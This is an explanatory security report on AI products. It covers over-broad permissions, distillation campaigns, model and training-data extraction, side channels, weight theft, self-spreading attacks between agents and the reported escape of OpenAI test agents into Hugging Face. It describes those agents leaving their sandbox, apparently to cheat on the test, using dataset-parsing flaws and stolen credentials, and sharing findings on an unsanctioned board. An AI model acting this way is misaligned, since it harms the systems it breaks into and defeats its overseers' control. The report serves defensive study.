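The assistant is allowed to read all orders, but the man using the chat is allowed to read only his own, so the intersection of their permissions covers only his orders. To enforce that limit, every request has to carry proof of which person it is for, all the way to the database.

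The remaining defence is to check each request when it arrives, instead of relying on consent given months earlier. Pellow would apply the intersection rule at this point, and this is the only one of the four defences that directly fixes the confused deputy. Against a stolen token, the check has to cover more than permissions, because the token's permissions are valid. A rule that Drift could connect only from Salesloft's servers would have blocked the Tor traffic. An address rule would have been less useful against the six-hour campaign, whose traffic came from a legitimate company, and a limit on the number or type of requests might have worked better.

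For model keys, the most useful check is a spending limit. If Pellow's assistant spends $20 a day on reasoning (an invented figure), a cap of $100 would leave room for a busy day and prevent a six-figure bill. The key's holder shouldn't be able to change the cap, since some attackers ask for higher limits as soon as they get in. Pellow could also require a person to approve rare, expensive actions such as large refunds. If staff also had to approve hundreds of small refunds, they would probably stop reading the requests.

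### Why organisations still grant broad access

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. A program that sends invoices makes the same few requests every day, so its owner can list them. Pellow's assistant might need the courier's records for one customer and the code repository for the next. If its scope is too narrow, it fails in front of a customer and somebody complains that afternoon. If the scope is too broad, nothing visible happens until a thief uses it, possibly years later. (Several permissions that look harmless separately can also add up to a dangerous one.)

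The available choices also encourage people to grant broad access. Some services offer only coarse scopes, such as all of a mailbox or none of it, and clicking "Allow All" is quicker than reading a list of permissions. The person who clicks it gets a working tool immediately, while the employer carries most of the risk. Vercel's settings apparently allowed one employee to make that decision for a work account, so this could go wrong even if the employee wasn't careless.

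Access also tends to stay broad once granted. LiteLLM, for example, had never reduced the permissions on the owner's token that its attacker used in October. After the Drift theft, Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum, but it could have done both earlier. Reviewing old permissions takes time, and a successful review has no visible result.

Pellow could require an administrator to approve any new application that asks for access to work accounts. At Vercel, this rule would have required a second person's approval before clicking "Allow All" gave an application access to the company's Google Workspace. It would also create a queue, and if it is slow, employees may move their work to personal accounts, where Pellow can't see what they connect.

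## Copying models and extracting private data

Attackers who steal an API key usually want to use the model or resell access to it. A competitor may instead want to copy the model, and can often do so through the interface that paying customers use. Other attackers want the model's training text, the questions people ask it, or its weights.

### Distillation through the public interface

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes a weaker "student" to give similar ones. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When a competitor does it without permission, the most valuable material is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which many providers now hide or summarise.

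Three American companies reported such campaigns in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one in which more than 100,000 prompts told Gemini to write its hidden reasoning in the user's language. Google said it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It blamed researchers and private companies around the world for such attempts, but named none.

In a memo quoted in The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

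Anthropic has published the most detail on distillation attacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused seven developers of such attacks.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
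|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

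In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so the two figures can't be added together.

A single request from one of these campaigns can look harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Request metadata led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

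Most of the accounts came from resellers that Anthropic calls proxy services, which get around its ban on customers in China. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime instead bought saved conversations from data vendors.

### Customers whose questions went elsewhere

Anthropic reports that some of these exchanges began as requests from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from large Chinese companies.

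Distillation put the customers in the September report at risk. Google Threat Intelligence Group had written in February that distillation doesn't typically put average users at risk, which holds if a competitor writes its own questions. If Pellow's gateway had sent its hard questions to one of these services, the names and addresses of Pellow's customers could have reached a company that Pellow had no contract with.

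### Hiding the reasoning

Claude's interface returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that a later request can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text of the reasoning. Anthropic's newer "preserved thinking" feature stops new accounts from changing the messages that come before the reasoning, which was a common way to make Claude reveal it.

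Attackers test such defences systematically. One developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Attackers also respond to defences by targeting other models. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

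In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI recommended watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. Altering answers seems risky because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without being told.

### Attack or breach of contract

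China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese expert rejected Anthropic's claims. The expert had run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

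The Global Times also complains that the American advisory gives no evidence. The advisory contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but neither was released before August 2025. Anthropic's reports are much more specific, though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and outsiders can't inspect its logs.

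Even if the facts are right, people disagree about whether distillation is theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it a form of intellectual property theft that violates Google's terms of service, but says it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the service. Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers also trained their models on other people's work, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

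Copying a model is a separate issue from how the copier got access to it. A customer who pays under its own name and trains a model on the answers has probably broken a contract. Someone who opens thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys has committed fraud, whatever they do with the answers. Most of what Anthropic describes is this kind of fraud.

By mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US can stop the practice. Defences against distillation may still be slowing it down. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports delays to major Chinese releases, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5.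 But new limits on overseas computing arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the defences and how much from the limits.

### Recovering a model's internals

Distillation copies behaviour. In 2024 researchers showed that a model's answers could also reveal some of the numbers inside it.

Just before a language model picks its next text token, it holds a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far. It multiplies this by a matrix W to get a score for every text token in its vocabulary:

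scores = W h

W has one row for each text token and d columns, where d is the model's width. Companies often keep the width secret because it helps others estimate the model's size.

Every vector of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so at most d of them can be linearly independent, no matter how many the attacker collects. A matrix made of n such vectors therefore has a rank of at most d, and in practice the rank equals d once n is larger than d.

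Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, and the attacker collects 3,000 score vectors from different prompts. The attacker puts them in a matrix with 50,000 rows and 3,000 columns and computes its 3,000 singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. The first 2,048 are clearly above zero, and the other 952 are close to zero because they contain only rounding errors. The attacker finds the width by counting the values before the drop. With 2,000 vectors there would be no drop, and the attacker would learn only that the width is at least 2,000.

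In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted part of the models behind real services. The services returned probabilities for only a few likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token. By raising one token's score after another, the researchers reconstructed complete score vectors. For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, and confirmed the models' widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

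OpenAI then changed its interface so that raising scores no longer affected the probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its interface. Slower versions of the attack remained possible, but their gains are modest. In the example above, the final matrix has about 102 million numbers, and the attacker still knows nothing about the layers before it. A competitor who wants the model's abilities would do much better with distillation.

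### Getting training data back out

A model can also reveal its training text, which matters to Pellow because it trained its small model on customers' support tickets. Researchers study two attacks of this kind. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a piece of text tries to tell whether it was in the training data. In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the model to write out training text they don't have.

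Membership inference attacks usually identify training text by how well the model predicts it. The common measure of success, AUC, is the chance that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that most attacks barely beat guessing on pretraining data. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried an attack that needs far more computation because it trains many comparison models, and its AUC was still below 0.7 in practical settings.

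Some higher scores in earlier papers were misleading. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that a simple program could beat published attacks without using the model. In many tests, the outside texts were newer than the training texts, so dates and topical words were enough to tell them apart. A fair test needs both sets of text to come from the same source and period.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted verbatim training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. After a while it sometimes output passages from its training data instead, including people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, counting only those that matched a long stretch of text already on the web.

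*Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), measured how much of a book a model would reproduce in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

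No model would produce passages that long by chance. But Harry Potter is a poor guide to the risk of someone extracting a support ticket, because the book is widely copied and quoted on the web, and models memorise repeated text far more readily. All four models are also old now.

Pellow's tickets appear in a small dataset that the model may have gone through several times, which makes memorisation more likely than in pretraining. The easiest defence is to remove names, addresses and duplicates before training. A stronger one, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the weights much. Google used it for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. The noise lowered the model's quality, which Google compared to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

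### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone watching a network can learn about a conversation without getting anything from the model. Encryption hides the words but not the length or timing of each message, and information can leak through these, which is called a side channel.

Chat services often send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If each piece travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from these lengths. It reconstructed 29% of answers accurately and identified the topic of 55%. Several providers responded by padding their messages or sending several tokens together.

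Padding didn't end the problem, because timing and overall traffic patterns remain visible. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested whether an observer could use the traffic of 28 models to identify conversations about money laundering. For many of the models, the researchers estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

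Suppose an internet provider carries a million conversations, 100 of them about the topic. The observer would correctly identify 5 to 20 people. That is a poor way to find out what one person asked, but it could be very useful to a government that wants a list of suspects.

The researchers tried random padding, grouping tokens and adding fake packets, and each made the attack less accurate without stopping it. Padding also uses bandwidth. If the average token has 4 characters and the provider pads every token to 16, it sends four times as much text. That is still little data compared with video, so the bigger drawback is probably the delay when a provider groups tokens.

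### Shared caches

Prompt caching creates another side channel. To save money, a provider can store its calculations for the opening text that many prompts share and reuse them, so the next prompt that starts the same way gets a faster reply.

If customers share this cache, the speed of a reply reveals whether somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker who suspects that Pellow's standing instructions start with a certain sentence can send that sentence and time the reply. In principle, the attacker can then extend the guess a little at a time, though each step takes many requests and the stored text may expire before the attacker finishes. Gu and colleagues found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

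Giving each customer a separate cache closes this channel but loses much of the saving. SafeKV (2025) reports that isolating only sensitive text gave up to 2.66 times the throughput of full isolation and blocked 94% to 97% of the timing attacks tested. Pellow could reasonably use full isolation on its small server, where few users would share a cache anyway.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who gets the weights has the whole model. They can run it without paying the developer, remove its safety training and study it for weaknesses. The developer can't revoke the copy as it could an access token. The thief first has to get into the developer's systems through a server flaw, a stolen login or an insider.

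Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional working for several weeks | $10,000 |
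| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months | $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred specialists working for a year, with a state's resources | $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand specialists working for years, on a leading state's top priority | $1 billion |

Developers seldom say which level they have reached. When Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That is close to level 3, which also covers insiders, and well short of level 4. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's dangerous abilities. Both companies were describing aims, which don't show how well the defences would hold up against a real attempt.

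Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, which works because the weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would lose some quality, and the copy would still take over four days at the slower speed. The limit is harder to apply to a server that also has to send answers to millions of customers.

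The known leaks took much less effort than the attacks in RAND's upper levels. In 2022 intruders took software from NovelAI, a company that makes story and image generators, and its image models soon circulated online. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a model that Mistral had given the customer early access to.

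Pellow's small model is worth little to a rival, since anyone can download the original. But the weights on Pellow's server also contain traces of its customers' tickets. A thief who copied the weights could try to extract ticket text for as long as they liked, with no spending cap or monitoring to stop them.

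## Attacks that spread between agents or are run by agents

Pellow's assistant exchanges messages with the courier's agent, so trouble at the courier can reach Pellow even if Pellow's own systems are sound. People often merge three different claims about agents and attacks:

- An agent can be attacked. A poisoned skill makes Pellow's assistant leak customer data.
- An agent can carry an attack onward. The compromised assistant sends the courier's agent a message that compromises it too.
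- An agent can conduct an attack. Somebody else's agent breaks into Pellow's server, as a human intruder might.

Attackers have compromised agents in real incidents, and agents have carried out real break-ins, but almost all the evidence that agents pass attacks on to one another comes from laboratories. These threats also need different defences. If Pellow stopped using agents, nobody could compromise its assistant or use it to reach the courier, but somebody else's agent could still break into Pellow's server.

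### How an attack passes from one agent to another

Suppose a stranger writes a delivery note telling any agent that reads it to copy the note into its next status report. The courier's agent does so. Pellow's assistant reads the report, which really is from the courier, and copies the text into a message to the lamp manufacturer's agent.

The text can also spread without a direct message. If the assistant puts it in a shared file, every agent that opens the file is exposed. An agent that saves the text as a note can send it out again weeks later, after it has been removed everywhere else.

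Each step is ordinary prompt injection, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would stop it. But the attacker has to get the text into only one agent, and the agents then pass it to each other. Truong-Le and colleagues count an attack as multi-agent only if this kind of interaction between agents is central to it.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews early experiments. Morris II hid a self-copying prompt in an email, and each assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt. Agent Smith put one altered image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. As the agents chatted in pairs, the jailbreak in the image spread to almost all of them.

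*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also found that ten of 15 published designs for teams of trading agents pass free text between agents, which is all such an attack needs.

Newer experiments use more realistic agents. The attack in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between different agent frameworks already in use. It spread through files that the agents save and later reload automatically, so nobody had to click on anything. Training a model to rank its developer's instructions above other text doesn't directly deal with this, because the agent reloads the attacker's text from its own files.

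*AgentWorm* (2026) measured how far an attack could spread along a chain of agents. In 30 trials that began with a web page, the attack made an average of 4.1 of five possible hops. Each hop succeeded 86% of the time if the attack had got that far. But the researchers set up each agent to pass its output to the next, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents at different companies would come into contact.

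### When an attack grows and when it dies out

The simplest model of spread needs only two numbers:

new compromises per compromised agent = contacts × chance that each contact succeeds

Epidemiologists call the average number of new infections caused by each infection the reproduction number, R. If each compromised agent contacts ten others and 8% of contacts succeed, R is 0.8. Starting from 100 compromised agents, the first round adds 80, the second adds 64, and the tenth adds only about 11. If each agent contacts twenty others at the same success rate, R is 1.6 and the tenth round adds about 11,000.

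So Pellow can help stop an outbreak without making its assistant immune. Halving the number of agents the assistant can message lowers R as much as halving the chance that each message works. But at *AgentWorm*'s 86% success rate, even two contacts give an R of 1.72, so a limit on contacts would have to be very strict to stop an outbreak on its own.

The model leaves out how long an agent stays compromised, so "contacts" has to mean all the contacts an agent makes before somebody cleans it up. *AgentWorm* assumes a 5% chance of clean-up in each round of messages, so the average compromise lasts 20 rounds. An agent that contacts ten new agents per round would reach 200 in that time and, at an 8% success rate, compromise 16. If it contacted the same ten every round, it would compromise about six. Both numbers are above one, so an attack that seemed to be dying out would grow.

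*AgentWorm* calls the number of new compromises per round R0 and says that any value above 1 means a self-sustaining outbreak. But under its own clean-up assumption, any value above 0.05 would be enough. A cleaned agent can also be compromised again, so Pellow would gain little by resetting its assistant while the courier's agent was still sending the message.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, which is probably wrong for agents that run the same model. A message that works on one of them will tend to work on the rest, and a message that fails once may keep failing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such shared causes, repeated contacts and limited capacity among the factors that shift the threshold. It concludes that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be inferred from a single-step benchmark.

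The shape of the network matters as well. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives a standard result for networks in which every link is equally risky. An outbreak persists if

β / δ > 1 / λ

where β is the rate at which the attack crosses a link, δ is the rate at which agents recover, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections. Take 101 agents in a ring, each linked to two neighbours. Here λ is 2, so β has to be more than half of δ. Now link 100 agents to a single hub instead. The average agent still has about two links, but λ is 10, and the attack persists once β is more than a tenth of δ. A hub that everyone talks to makes an outbreak much easier to sustain, even though the average number of contacts has hardly changed.

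If each infected agent contacts twenty others and has an 8% chance of infecting each one, an outbreak that starts from one agent still dies out about a third of the time, because the first few agents may happen to infect nobody.

A few agents often cause most of the infections. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an attack that spread through shared files and the agents' memories. In one run with Kimi-K2.6, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no agent infected more than three others. The agents that spread the attack most were those whose files the others read most, and a single file could cause most of an outbreak. Pellow would therefore do better to concentrate on checking the few files that every agent reads than to spread the same effort over all files.

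### What experiments on network shape found

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared five-agent networks over five rounds of messages. In a star, four agents exchange messages with a fifth, central agent. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. The researchers fitted a spreading rate and a recovery rate to attacks on agent teams built with four popular frameworks.

| Framework | Shape | Spreading rate | Recovery rate | Final attack success |
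|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 42.2% |
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 96.1% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 99.7% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 94.4% |

The stars had both the lowest and the highest success rates, so these results don't show that either shape is safer. Because each framework appears with only one shape, the effect of the shape also can't be separated from that of the software. The recovery rates are all close to zero, which means that once an agent had accepted the attacker's message, it almost never went back to normal by itself. *AgentWorm* found the same in its main tests, so clean-up from outside is essential.

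The way a group of agents reaches its decision affects how many of them an attacker has to sway. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) tests how bias injected into a network of five identical agents affects decisions like those made in hiring, healthcare and finance. In its fully connected networks, the agents decide by majority vote, so an attacker would have to sway three of the five. In its chains, the last agent decides, so an attacker would have to sway only that one.

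There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a self-copying attack spreading between different organisations' agents in the wild. Attacks on software packages spread similarly, since each batch of stolen publishing tokens lets attackers poison more packages, but they don't need agents to spread.

### The two ways into Hugging Face

The best-documented attack run by agents took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test.

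Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which the agents first took over someone else's code-testing program on the public internet and used it as a base. The program didn't require a login, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

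Both ways into Hugging Face went through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Anyone can upload a dataset, and the company's servers open it, for example to return its first rows.

The agents' first way in used HDF5, a file format that lets a dataset keep some of its data in other files. They uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server, which read those files and returned their contents as data. The contents included the program's source code and its environment variables, with working credentials. Elastic notes that the agents had earlier tried to make the server fetch internal web addresses, but a list of permitted addresses blocked them. The list didn't restrict access to files on the server itself.

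The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* stresses that the format worked as documented and ran no code from the attacker. A malware scanner would have had no malicious code to find in such a file.

The second way in did let the agents run code. A dataset's settings could contain expressions in Jinja, the language chat templates are written in, and Hugging Face's software evaluated them without a restricted environment. This gave the agents control of a program inside the company's production systems.

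Neither route involved fooling a model, so the break-in isn't evidence that agents are easy to trick. Hugging Face would have been just as vulnerable to a human attacker.

### From one server to the internal network

Lateral movement means going from the first compromised system to others it can reach. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how the agents did this, mostly by using credentials.

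| What the agents gained | What they used | The weakness behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of the machine they were on | Credentials from the cloud provider's internal service | Data-processing jobs could reach that service |
| Identity tokens they could create themselves | A signing key | The key was among secrets that a compromised job could read |
| Administrator rights | A shared connector's credential | A setup error had given the connector full rights |
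| Access to the internal network | A key for the company's private network | The key was in the environment where jobs ran |
| Permission to change source code | An internal GitHub app | The app had write access |

With the network key, the agents could reach 181 devices. Tailscale, which provides the private network, argues that network logs, safer default settings and identity checks tied to each program could have reduced the risk.

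OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the dataset servers' workers, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public evidence, found that the agents also searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test.

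The agents did much less damage to customers than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets related to the test. Its published models and software packages were unaffected. But according to OpenAI, the agents changed a private code repository and triggered its automatic build process. Nobody merged or released the change. If a malicious change had gone into published software, the break-in could have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users.

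### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. The system flagged the break-in only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through internal systems. According to noze, several security tools had produced alerts, but nobody connected them or raised their priority during the attack. SANS adds that each early probe looked too minor to escalate. Hugging Face now aims to page somebody within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week.

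The agents' traffic was also hard to recognise because they sent commands and stolen data through public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face, instead of running their own control server. Blocking websites by reputation would have achieved little, since these sites are generally trusted.

The company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attackers' commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. It didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

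### What the agents passed to one another

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, which was missing a small part of the activity.

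The board let the agents use each other's discoveries. One agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them. Others reused a production credential that an earlier agent had stolen. Stopping one agent would have achieved little, because the others already had what it found. To shut them out, a defender would have had to revoke every credential that any of them had seen.

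Harmful behaviour spread between agents here, which fits the hypothesis in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that one agent's rare misbehaviour can reach separate agents through a shared resource, and that agents open to it then amplify it. But these agents picked up the behaviour by reading about a way to cheat, not from a self-copying message planted by an outsider. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible to complete honestly, and cheating suited their own goals. A courier's agent would have no such reason to help Pellow's assistant break into anything.

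Bruce Schneier compares the incident on his blog to the Morris worm of 1988, because both were experiments that got out of the laboratory. The worm copied itself from computer to computer, but OpenAI's agents ran at OpenAI and controlled Hugging Face's machines remotely. So the break-in is strong evidence that agents can carry out an attack, but much weaker evidence that an attack can spread from one company's agents to another's.

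### Other attacks run by agents

Criminals have used agents too, as with the fake Llama model and the credential campaign that Google reported in September. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, Jadepuffer. A later version searched company networks for trained AI models, which are attractive ransom targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may not have a backup. Google said in September, after Sysdig's report, that it had seen no fully autonomous attack in the wild, so the two companies probably define "fully autonomous" differently.

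SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the Hugging Face attack was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar methods. Once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on service credentials, so the usual remedies of narrow permissions and short-lived credentials still apply.

Defenders can also exploit an agent's persistence. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Pellow could leave an unused key on its model server and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. No employee or program has a reason to use that key, so even one attempt would justify waking someone to investigate.

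## Why more connections and more autonomy widen the attack surface

The March attack on LiteLLM started in a vulnerability scanner and spread to the machines of people who may never have heard of the scanner. Cases like this support a common argument that AI products become easier to attack as they connect to more things and act with less supervision. The argument is plausible, but some of it relies on calculations whose assumptions don't hold in real systems. Testing it also requires a way to compare attack surfaces.

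### Measuring an attack surface

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed such a measure for ordinary software. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, list three kinds of resource that an attacker can use:

- Methods are the pieces of a program that take data in (entry points) or send it out (exit points).
- Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program.
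- Data items are stored files or records that both the program and an outsider can reach.

Simply counting these would be misleading, because taking over a method with administrator rights does more harm than taking over one without them. Each resource therefore gets a weight:

weight = damage potential / effort

Damage potential depends on a method's privileges, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must get first. Adding up the weights gives separate totals for methods, channels and data items.

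Suppose Pellow's assistant only answers emails and chat messages about orders, and Pellow then adds a tool that issues refunds through a payment company. The table gives invented scores from 1 to 5 for damage and effort.

| Resource | Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a stranger's email | Method | 3 / 1 = 3.0 | 5 / 1 = 5.0 |
| Reading a signed-in customer's message | Method | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 5 / 2 = 2.5 |
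| Reading the payment company's reply | Method | none | 5 / 5 = 1.0 |
| Email connection | Channel | 2 / 1 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chat connection | Channel | 2 / 2 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Payment connection | Channel | none | 2 / 5 = 0.4 |
| Saved notes | Data item | 2 / 1 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Refund records | Data item | none | 2 / 5 = 0.4 |

The total rises from 4.5 to 8.5 for methods, from 3.0 to 3.4 for channels, and from 2.0 to 2.4 for data items. The new entry points add little because an attacker would have to get inside the payment company to use them. Three quarters of the increase for methods comes from the two methods Pellow already had. Previously, a stranger's email could at worst expose order details, but now it might also trigger a refund. If the refund tool refused any request prompted by an email, the first row would stay at 3.0.

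The measure is meant for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of the same assistant. A higher total means an attacker can probably exploit whatever bugs exist with less effort or do more damage with them. The measure leaves out side channels, so it wouldn't count the leaks from message timing and size. Manadhata and colleagues checked their method against a survey of 20 system administrators and two years of Microsoft's security bulletins, none of which involved AI agents.

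### More parts, more possible links

In a system with n parts, each part could connect to n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

possible links = n(n − 1) / 2

A system with six parts has 15 possible links between them, and one with twelve has 66, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the links that somebody might need to check.

Most possible links are never made, though. Pellow's courier has no connection to the small model's training data. If eleven parts each connect only to the assistant, the twelve-part system has 11 links instead of the possible 66.

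Tools that never communicate directly can still affect each other through the model, because it reads all their results in the same context. Text from a courier's tool, for example, can affect what the assistant does with a payment tool. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, point out that the version of MCP they studied defined no boundaries between servers. They measured how often attacks succeeded when one connected server was hostile, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all of which are old now.

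| Connected servers | Possible links between them | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 78.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often with each increase in the number of servers, but the success rate grew much more slowly than the number of possible links. This makes sense because an attack from one hostile server depends mainly on that server's own links, and each new server adds only one. The formula for possible links therefore overstates the danger from a single bad component. It is a better guide to how much needs checking when nobody knows which component is bad.

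Attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time when the models used tools through MCP, compared with 19.7% when the models had direct access to equivalent tools.

### More suppliers, more chances of a bad one

Pellow depends on packages, models, connectors and services from outside. If each has a probability p of going bad in a given year, then n of them all stay sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes bad is

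1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, that is 39.5% for 50 components and 86.6% for 200.

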